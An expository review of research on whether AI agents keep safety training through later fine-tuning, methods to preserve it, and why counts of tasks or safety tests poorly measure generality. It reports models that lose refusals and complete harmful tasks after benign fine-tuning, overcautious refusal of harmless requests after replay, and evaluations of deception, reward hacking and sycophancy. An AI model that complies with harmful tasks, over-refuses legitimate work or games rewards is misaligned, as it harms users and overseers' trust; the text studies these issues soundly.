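Training a model to act as an agent can also increase the harm it is able to do. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained several models on harmless examples of web browsing or coding. Llama 3.1's success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%, but its completion of harmful web tasks also rose, from 24% to 62%, and its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed similarly after training on code, with refusals falling from 20% to 3%.

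Qwen2.5 seems to have completed more harmful tasks after web training because it became more capable, although Hahm and colleagues interpret such increases as a loss of safety. It completed 57% of the tasks, up from 14%, but it also refused 13%, up from 3%. Before the training, it had failed at most of them without refusing. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate hardly changed, from 40% before training on code to 37% after.

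Developers should respond differently to an agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests than to one that never refused them, though the difference matters little to a victim. The first needs its old behaviour restored, and the second needs safety training it has not yet had.

### Whether the model forgets or overrides its training

A model that stops refusing harmful requests after further training may still have the ability to refuse them. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce compliance with harmful requests to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A model that had to learn refusal from nothing would probably need more. General-knowledge scores held up during the repair, but they don't measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

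The researchers also looked inside Llama and found that the refusal signal still grew stronger from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but a signal favouring compliance grew even stronger. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 97% of the difference between the two signals. They conclude that the final layer controls the switch from refusal to compliance. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would have restored the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

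Gradient conflict was again a poor explanation for the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the harmless examples that should conflict least with safety. Fine-tuning on those examples still led Llama to comply with more than half of harmful requests. One method reduced the damage compared with random examples, while the other made it slightly worse in one of three cases.

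If fine-tuning only overrides refusals, a developer may be able to bring them back without more training. Hahm and colleagues made their Llama web agent begin every reply with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22% to 10%. When they instead had another model search for suitable opening words, refusals of harmful web tasks rose by about 68 percentage points on average, and success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8%.

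### Safety that lasted in agents

All of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously, and found that safety training lasted much better.

The experiment used four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and a set of 144 tasks called ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to give a patient a larger dose of a diabetes drug but does not say how much. Qwen2.5 guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Other language models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and this attempt scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

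All four models scored poorly on safety from the start, although their developers had given them safety training. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so, but they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness. The training used pairs of attempts at the same task and taught the model to prefer the one with the higher score. Plaut trained the models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using three random splits. No model was tested by the judge whose scores had been used to train it.

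To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

safety persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Suppose a model scores 2.6 for safety after safety training alone and 1.4 after helpfulness training alone. If it scores 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence is (2.3 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4) = 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the safety gain survived. A persistence of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the gain, and 1 would mean that it had not affected safety.

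On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted at both strengths of training Plaut tried, although individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training at one strength and 4% at the other.

Helpfulness also tended to fall as safety rose. Across all the training methods, a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once did not clearly improve both and only produced another point near the same line.

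An agent can avoid this trade-off and score 3 on both safety and helpfulness by looking up the missing information and then acting. The training data included attempts by GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness, while the four open models began at 1.4 to 1.7 for safety. Plaut had far fewer suitable pairs for training on both scores at once, which may be why the models did not learn to score well on both.

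### Why the chat results differ

In chat tests, safety usually means refusing, and ordinary training examples nearly always show a model doing what the user asked. Training on these examples can therefore make a model less likely to refuse, even if none of them is harmful. Most ToolEmu requests call for care rather than refusal, and asking the user for a missing dose, for example, is both safe and fairly helpful. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained agent may already be close to a good strategy for helpfulness, so further training would change it little.

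The experiments also differ in other ways. Plaut's two stages used the same 72 tasks, whereas the chat models' later training used data unrelated to safety. Plaut's training method also penalised large departures from the starting model. That penalty alone can't explain the result, because it applied equally to the safety stage, which changed the models much more.

Another possibility is that the helpfulness training was weak, which Plaut considers unlikely but can't rule out. In that case, persistence would be close to 1 even if the safety training was fragile. The results from the reverse order fit this explanation, since safety training prevailed whether it came first or second. The 84% is good evidence that safe habits can survive further training on the same kind of work, but much weaker evidence that they would survive training on unrelated coding problems. Testing that would only require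 changing the second stage of training.

### Resistance to harmful training

OpenAI ran a harsher test on the model it had trained to show beneficial traits such as truthfulness. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned this model and a comparison model to give bad medical advice, then measured how far each model's scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in comparison model | Fall after beneficial training |
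|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health conversations, professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, so the harmful training clearly worked on both. But the damage spread much less to other areas in the model with beneficial training. We would expect this if the beneficial training had strengthened a general character that narrow training could not easily change.

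However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding might have made a model just as resistant. Their other experiments used a comparison model that did have standard reinforcement learning. Until someone repeats the harmful fine-tuning on that model, it is unclear whether the beneficial training is why the finished model was more resistant.

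### The safety tax

The safety tax, the loss of skill caused by safety training, varies a lot between models. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, its general-knowledge score fell from 68.6 to 63.1 and its score on school science questions fell from 82.2 to 72.5. Qwen2.5 lost only 0.5 and 2.8 points on the same tests.

Much of Llama's loss may have been avoidable. With only 256 safety examples, it scored 66.5 and 79.7 on the same two tests and also complied with none of the harmful requests. The larger set of 10,000 safety examples made refusals somewhat more durable. After further training on the 100 harmless examples, the model with 10,000 safety examples complied with 60% of harmful requests, while the one with 256 complied with 86%. A developer who tested the two models only before this further training would have seen that the larger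 set lowered scores, but not that it made refusals more durable.

How much a model loses from safety training also depends on what that training teaches. Every safety example in Guo and colleagues' data was a refusal. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct instead and found no loss of skill on their tests. In Plaut's experiment, agents became less helpful as they learned to ask questions before acting.

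### Replaying safety data

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to keep training the model on the old task. Alssum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to be safe, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics or code with several kinds of protection against forgetting. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards and how well it learned the new skill.

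| Protection | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Replaying safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Removing conflicting updates | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Merging | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

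The replay method stores some safety examples along with the safe model's outputs, then penalises the model for departing from those outputs during later training. The stored examples amounted to only 5% of the new data, but they nearly eliminated the loss of safety while lowering the score on the new skill by two to three points.

Replay can also make a model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics data with some harmful examples mixed in. The model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while the unprotected model refused 1.3%. An office agent with this problem might refuse a legitimate question about a chemical spill.

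Replayed examples also need to cover the kinds of work the agent does. Jan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, after training on code, answered all of the harmful translation requests. Mixing in safety examples about writing reduced this to 74%, while examples covering all four types of task reduced it to zero. After training on translation itself, the model still answered 35%, even with the broader set. The broader set also made Gemini less helpful after two of the four kinds of training, reducing the share of safe requests it answered from about 95% to 83%.

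Filtering the new data is not a substitute for replay. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on simulated records of tool use that included harmful actions. After fine-tuning, the model leaked confidential information about 24% of the time in a test, up from 4.6%. Removing the harmful actions from the records before training made no meaningful difference.

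### Restricting updates

The method in the table above that removes conflicting updates is a one-sided form of gradient surgery. It changes the new task's gradient but never the gradient from the stored safety examples. It protected safety about as well as replay did, with little loss in the new skill.

Gradient surgery may succeed here because the aim differs from that of multitask training, where it has seldom beaten a plain sum of losses. A developer who wants to protect one task can accept slower progress on another, and ordinary fine-tuning gives safety no weight. The method was less effective when the new data included harmful examples. After mathematics training, the model complied with 16.6% of harmful requests, compared with 2.3% for replay.

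A developer without safety data can limit how the weights change. One common technique, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. After training on Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples, Llama complied with 2% of harmful requests when LoRA was used and 75% when all the weights could change. LoRA's protection weakened with more training, and compliance reached 45% with 5,000 examples. LoRA does not guarantee safety, since Alssum and colleagues used it in all their runs, including the unprotected one that reached 66%.

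Joshi and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution: testing for forgetting when choosing the training settings. For Qwen2.5, three tests covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led them to the same settings as their full set of nine. This would help a developer avoid needless damage, but only to abilities that decline along with the ones tested, which may not include asking for a missing drug dose.

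### Merging models

Merging might avoid the problem by keeping safety training separate from other training until the end. Alssum and colleagues tested a method that compares the safe model and the fine-tuned model with the original and, for each weight, keeps the larger change. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and later training brought it back to 0.1 above the original, the merged model keeps the 0.3 increase. This method restored some of the lost safety but did worse than replay, and it lowered the code score by six points.

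The fine-tuned model had started from the safe one, so that is not quite a test of merging separate specialists. *SafeGene* comes closer by adding a reusable set of safety weights, called an adapter, to models already fine-tuned for a task. On average, the adapter lowered the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 28.4%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, and task accuracy stayed at about 90%. So safety training can survive being combined with other training, though more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

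*To Mix or To Merge* and Zhu and colleagues tested their merged specialists on skills, not safety. A specialist trained to ask before changing a patient's dose might lose that habit when merged with one trained to finish tasks quickly, even if the merged agent does well on every skill test.

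## Why the number of tasks is a poor measure of generality

Developers often cite the number of tasks an agent was trained on as evidence of its generality, but a high number is reassuring only if the tasks cover different skills. DeepMind introduced Gato as an agent trained on 604 distinct tasks. Developers of newer agents tend to cite the number of training environments, which are simulated settings that produce problems and score the agent's attempts. These counts would measure generality well if every task added about the same breadth, but Gato's task list shows how unequal tasks can be.

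### What Gato's 604 tasks were

Reed and colleagues list 596 control tasks, in which Gato had to act, and eight datasets of text and images. Of the control tasks, 254 come from DM Lab, a collection of first-person 3D levels, and 110 come from the DM Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a cart.

The Control Suite part of the list contains only about 30 different tasks, listed in up to four versions each. The agent receives exact measurements of the simulated body in 30 entries and an image instead in 28. Two randomised versions add 26 entries each, one changing properties such as joint stiffness and density by 5% to 10% and the other by 20% to 40%. A further 38 tasks, called Modular RL, come from three simulated bodies with different limbs removed.

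The control tasks fall into about 11 families:

| Family | Tasks | Share of control tasks | Share of control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Lab | 254 | 42.6% | 11.0% |
| DM Control Suite | 110 | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| Atari | 79 | 13.3% | 22.9% |
| BabyAI (grid worlds with instructions) | 46 | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 45 | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Modular RL | 38 | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Procgen (arcade-style games) | 16 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
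| Manipulation Playground (robot arm) | 4 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Block stacking | 2 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Playroom | 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The effective number of task families summarises such a table in one figure. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is one family's share. Eleven equal families would give 11, and a list with nearly everything in one family would give close to 1. Gato's control tasks give 4.0 by number of tasks and 6.9 by share of training. The second figure is higher because the researchers sampled the domains roughly equally, so Gato's training was more varied than its list of tasks.

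The result depends on how the tasks are grouped. Reed and colleagues' table has 16 rows of control tasks. Treating each row as a family gives 4.6 and 11.4, while grouping the eight text and image datasets as a twelfth family gives 4.1 and 7.8. The formula also ignores how much the families differ from one another. It is still a useful check on the headline figure of 604, since none of these groupings gives a number near it.

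### What "over 450 tasks" meant

Reed and colleagues report that Gato scored above 50% of expert level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On their scale, 0% is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100% that of the specialist whose recordings Gato imitated. The graph behind the claim covers only simulated control tasks, so the eight datasets and the real robot arm do not belong in the 450 or the total.

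The choice of threshold matters much more. Gato passed 50% on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks, 80% on 35 of them and 90% on three. DeepMind could accurately have said that Gato succeeded at nearly all of these tasks or at hardly any. On the 30 basic Control Suite tasks, the count fell less between the 50% and 80% thresholds, from 21 to 18.

Gato had also trained on every task in this count, and by default the researchers began each test by showing it a recording of the task being done successfully. The 450 therefore measures how much of many specialists' behaviour one network could reproduce. That is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of how Gato would perform on a task it had not trained on. For the four tasks they held out, the researchers had to fine-tune the model because it could not process enough of a demonstration at once to learn from it directly.

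### What a count leaves out

Near-duplicate tasks are the easiest fault to see, and they are not unique to Gato. For *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 puzzles and games that an agent plays from images. They used GPT-5 to break recordings of play into small abilities, such as finding the target's position, and ended up with 72 core abilities. Thirty of the 200 puzzles and games were enough to cover all 72.

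The boundary between one task and the next is often arbitrary. Playroom counts as one of Gato's tasks and supplied 118 billion tokens of recordings, while DM Lab counts as 254 tasks and supplied 194 billion. MassiveText, which contains web pages, books, news and computer code, also counts as one. Gato's table includes 28 additional Atari tasks, but the appendix names only 13 games. Meng and colleagues report that their collection has 179 visual puzzles and games in one place and 202 in another.

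A count of tasks also doesn't measure how difficult they are. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) compares new tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal with older tasks set in the same environments. On its measure of depth, counted in turns, 34 of 35 older tasks scored 10 or less, while all 35 new ones scored at least 20. A developer's list of environments would be the same for either set.

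A task count also doesn't show whether the tasks interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues prepared two versions of the same environments, with identical rules, one using images and the other giving the same information as text. Training one model on all the environments, instead of a separate model on each, lowered the average score by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with images. Gato's 604 tasks include dozens of Atari games that a model trained only on Atari played better than Gato did. In simulated block stacking, a version of Gato trained only on stacking adapted to new shapes better overall than one trained on everything.

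### Generated worlds and advertised environments

Programs that generate tasks can make the count as large as anyone likes. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in XLand, a simulated 3D world. A later version of XLand had about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. All of them use simple objects under the same simulated physics, and their goals are built from relations such as holding one object or standing near another. Each independent yes-or-no option in a generator doubles the number of tasks, so ten options multiply it by 1,024 without necessarily requiring any new skill.

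In text, too, a program that asks a model to sort 20 different numbers can present them in about 2.4 billion billion orders, but these are all one task by any ordinary standard. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments with different rules. Training on more tasks within one environment improves expected performance there, but only training on more environments teaches an agent to adapt when the rules change.

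Generated variety can still be worth more than a long list of handmade tasks. Gato trained on 254 of the 255 DM Lab levels. Eighteen of the 255 build a new map for every attempt. The other 237 were designed to test a range of skills, but they keep nearly the same map and mainly change details such as wall colours and lighting. Counting levels gives the handmade ones 13 times the weight of the generated ones. XLand's designers also had better evidence of generality than a task count, because they tested their agents on handwritten games they had kept out of training, including hide-and-seek.

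Developers of language agents now report similar numbers. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, advertised its M2.5 model as trained in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments". The company said it had turned most of its own tasks and workspaces into environments, so many of them may involve the same few kinds of office and software work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes 1,827 environments for general agent work and lists 24,667 for coding, where a single reported software problem and its fix can count as one environment. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, count all of chess as one environment.

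The DeepSeek figures also show a limit of the effective number, which reflects the dominance of one family but can hide a great deal of variety among the others. If all the coding environments form one family and each of the 1,827 others is a family of its own, the effective number by count is only 1.15, because coding environments make up 93% of the total.

New tasks are also cheap. The terminal tasks cost about $1.08 each to generate, before testing. At that price, a developer could add 100,000 tasks for about one engineer's yearly salary. Some developers already discard much of what they collect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes keeping only coding sessions that were highly complex or that the model handled poorly, then removing those in which the agent's steps were too similar. This filtering improves the training set even though it lowers the final count.

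### The case for counting environments

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *RLVE*, that the number of tasks has some use as a measure of generality. They built 400 text environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, and set 50 aside for testing. They then trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and nothing else about the training changed. All four models did better on the held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. More data alone would not explain this, because even one environment can generate unlimited problems.

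The 50 test environments were a random sample from the same collection, so many of them probably had close relatives among the 256. Part of the gain may come from covering more of the collection, and improvement on unfamiliar kinds of problem may be smaller. Zeng and colleagues also tested on six outside benchmarks. Training a model on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on a set of 136,000 problems raised its average score by 3.37 points. More training on the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points, using over three times as much computing. This is good evidence that new variety helps, although the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model and the old problems did not.

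Adjusting the difficulty matters to the argument about counts because every model did worse when Zeng and colleagues trained on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty. After 400 steps of adaptive training, the hardest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single setting would have suited them all.

Results with tool-using agents are similar. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments went from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. Much of that increase came from one test, web search, which rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also found gains from more environments, but its 85 environments produced better results on one test than much larger rival collections. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on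 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics, which was outside its training, than one trained on 25,000 real coding problems. The two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety.

Zhu and colleagues got a different result when they held the computing budget fixed. They compared training on all 200 of their image environments, on 30 picked at random but spread evenly across categories, and on 30 chosen by a method that rewards new abilities and penalises similarity and opposed gradients. The table shows scores on environments outside the training set, for single-answer problems and multi-move games.

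| Training environments | 4 billion weights, one answer | 4 billion, many moves | 8 billion weights, one answer | 8 billion, many moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on the chosen 30 tasks gave the best results in every column. Training on all 200 beat training on a random 30 only in the longer games, where it left the smaller model worse than before training. The paper's headline figures are average relative gains of 95.6% for the chosen 30 and 43.4% for all 200. The held-out scores are a fairer test, because half of each average comes from environments used in training, which differed between the two sets.

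Because the training budget was fixed, each environment in the set of 200 received about 15% as much training as each in the set of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have received enough training, so the larger set might outperform the smaller one with more compute. The use of images may also explain why their results differ from those of Zeng and colleagues, since interference was much weaker in the text version.

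When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty for opposed gradients, the smaller model's held-out score in the longer games fell from 12.2 to 6.8. This is unusually good evidence that gradient conflict is a warning sign, though it comes from one model.

These experiments support using the number of training environments to compare agents when the environments come from the same collection. If a developer samples 256 environments instead of 16 from the same varied pool, the agent will probably cope better with the rest of the pool. Environments from different developers may differ in size, difficulty and overlap, so the experiments do not justify comparing their counts.

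### Other ways to measure generality

François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and ways of learning, the idea is roughly

efficiency = difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. On this view, Gato's training tasks are part of its experience, so they go in the denominator and lower its score unless they help it learn something new. This deals neatly with the problem of counting training tasks as breadth. But nobody knows how to measure the built-in knowledge of a language model that has read much of the internet, and Chollet's exact definition relies on the length of the shortest possible program, which no general method can calculate. The measure also gives little credit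 for skills a system already has. A model that learns slowly but already knows how to break into thousands of kinds of computer system would score poorly and still be dangerous.

*General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) separates how capable an agent is from how general it is. A fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Suppose there are ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. One agent solves every task up to level 5, and another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks, but the first is more general. Under this definition, interference between tasks would appear as failures on easy tasks, which a count of successes can hide.

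This measure needs a common scale of difficulty, and it is hard to say whether a spreadsheet task is harder than a game of Sokoban. How hard a task is for humans is a doubtful guide to how hard it is for machines. An agent that solves only the ten easiest tasks also counts as perfectly general under this measure, so the score means little unless the agent's capability is reported with it.

A statistical approach looks for common factors in benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, a single underlying factor may explain most of the differences between them, much as psychologists use general intelligence to explain human test results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between language models on standard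 benchmarks. However, that component depends on which models and tests are included. A strong common factor across written exams doesn't show that any of the models can do a physical task such as stacking blocks.

The remaining option is to keep whole families of tasks out of training and test on those. Meng and colleagues came close to this by training on one category of puzzle and testing on six. They measured a category's "transfer breadth" by adding up the improvements it produced. Cognition puzzles scored highest, at 33.1, with eight training environments. Algorithmic tasks scored 28.7 with 19 environments, and multi-step puzzles scored 28.6 with 21.

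Half of the cognition score came from other cognition puzzles, which isn't transfer to a new family. A fairer comparison uses only the four categories that neither model in a pair had trained on. On those categories, the model trained on cognition puzzles gained 14.2 points in total, compared with 12.3 for the one trained on algorithmic tasks. Against the model trained on multi-step puzzles, it gained 11.7 compared with about 13. Training on eight environments therefore worked about as well as training on 19 or 21, which is still evidence against using the number of tasks to measure generality.

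Testing on held-out task families comes closest to what a safety case needs, because a deployed agent will meet unfamiliar work. The results still depend on how someone defines a family. A language model's pretraining data may also include text about the held-out family, and a family is no longer held out once developers use its scores to choose between versions of the agent.

### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

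The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform competently "a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "distinct" presumably rules out counting 26 versions of the same simulated body with slightly different joints. But the definition does not specify how different two tasks must be, how many make a wide range, or what score is competent. An annex on identifying models with systemic risk refers to the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, as well as its ability to learn new ones.

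In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission avoided counting tasks by using training compute as a proxy. A model is presumed general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Gato shows how this works. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so its total was about

6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹

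which is only a twenty-seventh of the threshold. The Act's introductory text also treats a billion parameters, with large-scale training, as a sign of generality, and Gato just passes that mark. The two indicators therefore point in different directions for an agent that could chat, play games and move a robot arm.

Compute is useful to a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training ends and can't raise it by splitting one task into fifty. However, it measures only how much computation went into training a model, which could all have gone into one skill. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat the compute threshold as indicative and exclude a model trained only to transcribe speech, even if it exceeds the threshold. Such cases still depend on the range of distinct tasks a model can perform, which is undefined. Compute is a tolerable proxy for deciding who must file documents,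 but an evaluator can't use it to decide which abilities to test.

### Counting safety tests

Developers also report how many safety tests a model has passed, and this count has most of the same faults as a count of tasks. Suppose an agent passes 200 tests, of which 180 check that it refuses harmful requests in chat, 10 concern payments and 10 concern deleting files. The effective number of families is 1.2. If the agent passed another 100 chat tests, the total would rise to 300 but the effective number would fall to 1.1.

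Even when tests come from different families, a model's score on one may be a poor guide to its score on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and other conduct. They ranked the models on each evaluation and found an average correlation of 0.107 between the rankings. Randomly shuffling the scores usually gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029, so the link is probably real but weak. One component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

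EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both evaluate reward hacking, but their results did not correlate strongly.

A simple formula shows what this means for a long list of tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ, the average score on n tests correlates with the score on a new one by

ρ / √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.107 and n = 32, the formula gives 0.29. Jagadeesh and colleagues found 0.288 when they used the main component of the other 32 evaluations to predict the one left out. This fell to 0.165 when they removed the part of each score related to general capability. As n grows, the formula approaches the square root of ρ, which is 0.33, so even an unlimited number of similar tests would explain only about a tenth of the variation on the next one.

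These figures come from a small set of models by one company, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that set. The models may be so similar that small measurement errors distort their rankings, and a more varied group might show stronger correlations. Rankings also don't measure absolute safety. If all 13 models behaved almost perfectly on two tests, the correlation could be zero even though both results were good.

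Weak correlations between tests are a reason to run many different ones, because each adds information that the others lack. But they also weaken the inference that a model which passes 33 tests will behave well on the 34th. Choosing tests well can strengthen that inference. OpenAI's combined test of beneficial traits had an average correlation of 0.25 with the other evaluations, more than twice the usual figure, and a correlation of 0.84 with one benchmark of deception. That benchmark was among the best matches out of many, so the correlation may be weaker in new models.

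A safety report could therefore replace the total with separate results for each family of tests, including the worst one. It could also include a family that the developer didn't use to train the agent or to choose which version to release. For an office agent trained on payments and customer records, that family might be legitimate requests to change other people's calendars, some of which would cancel a medical appointment without warning.
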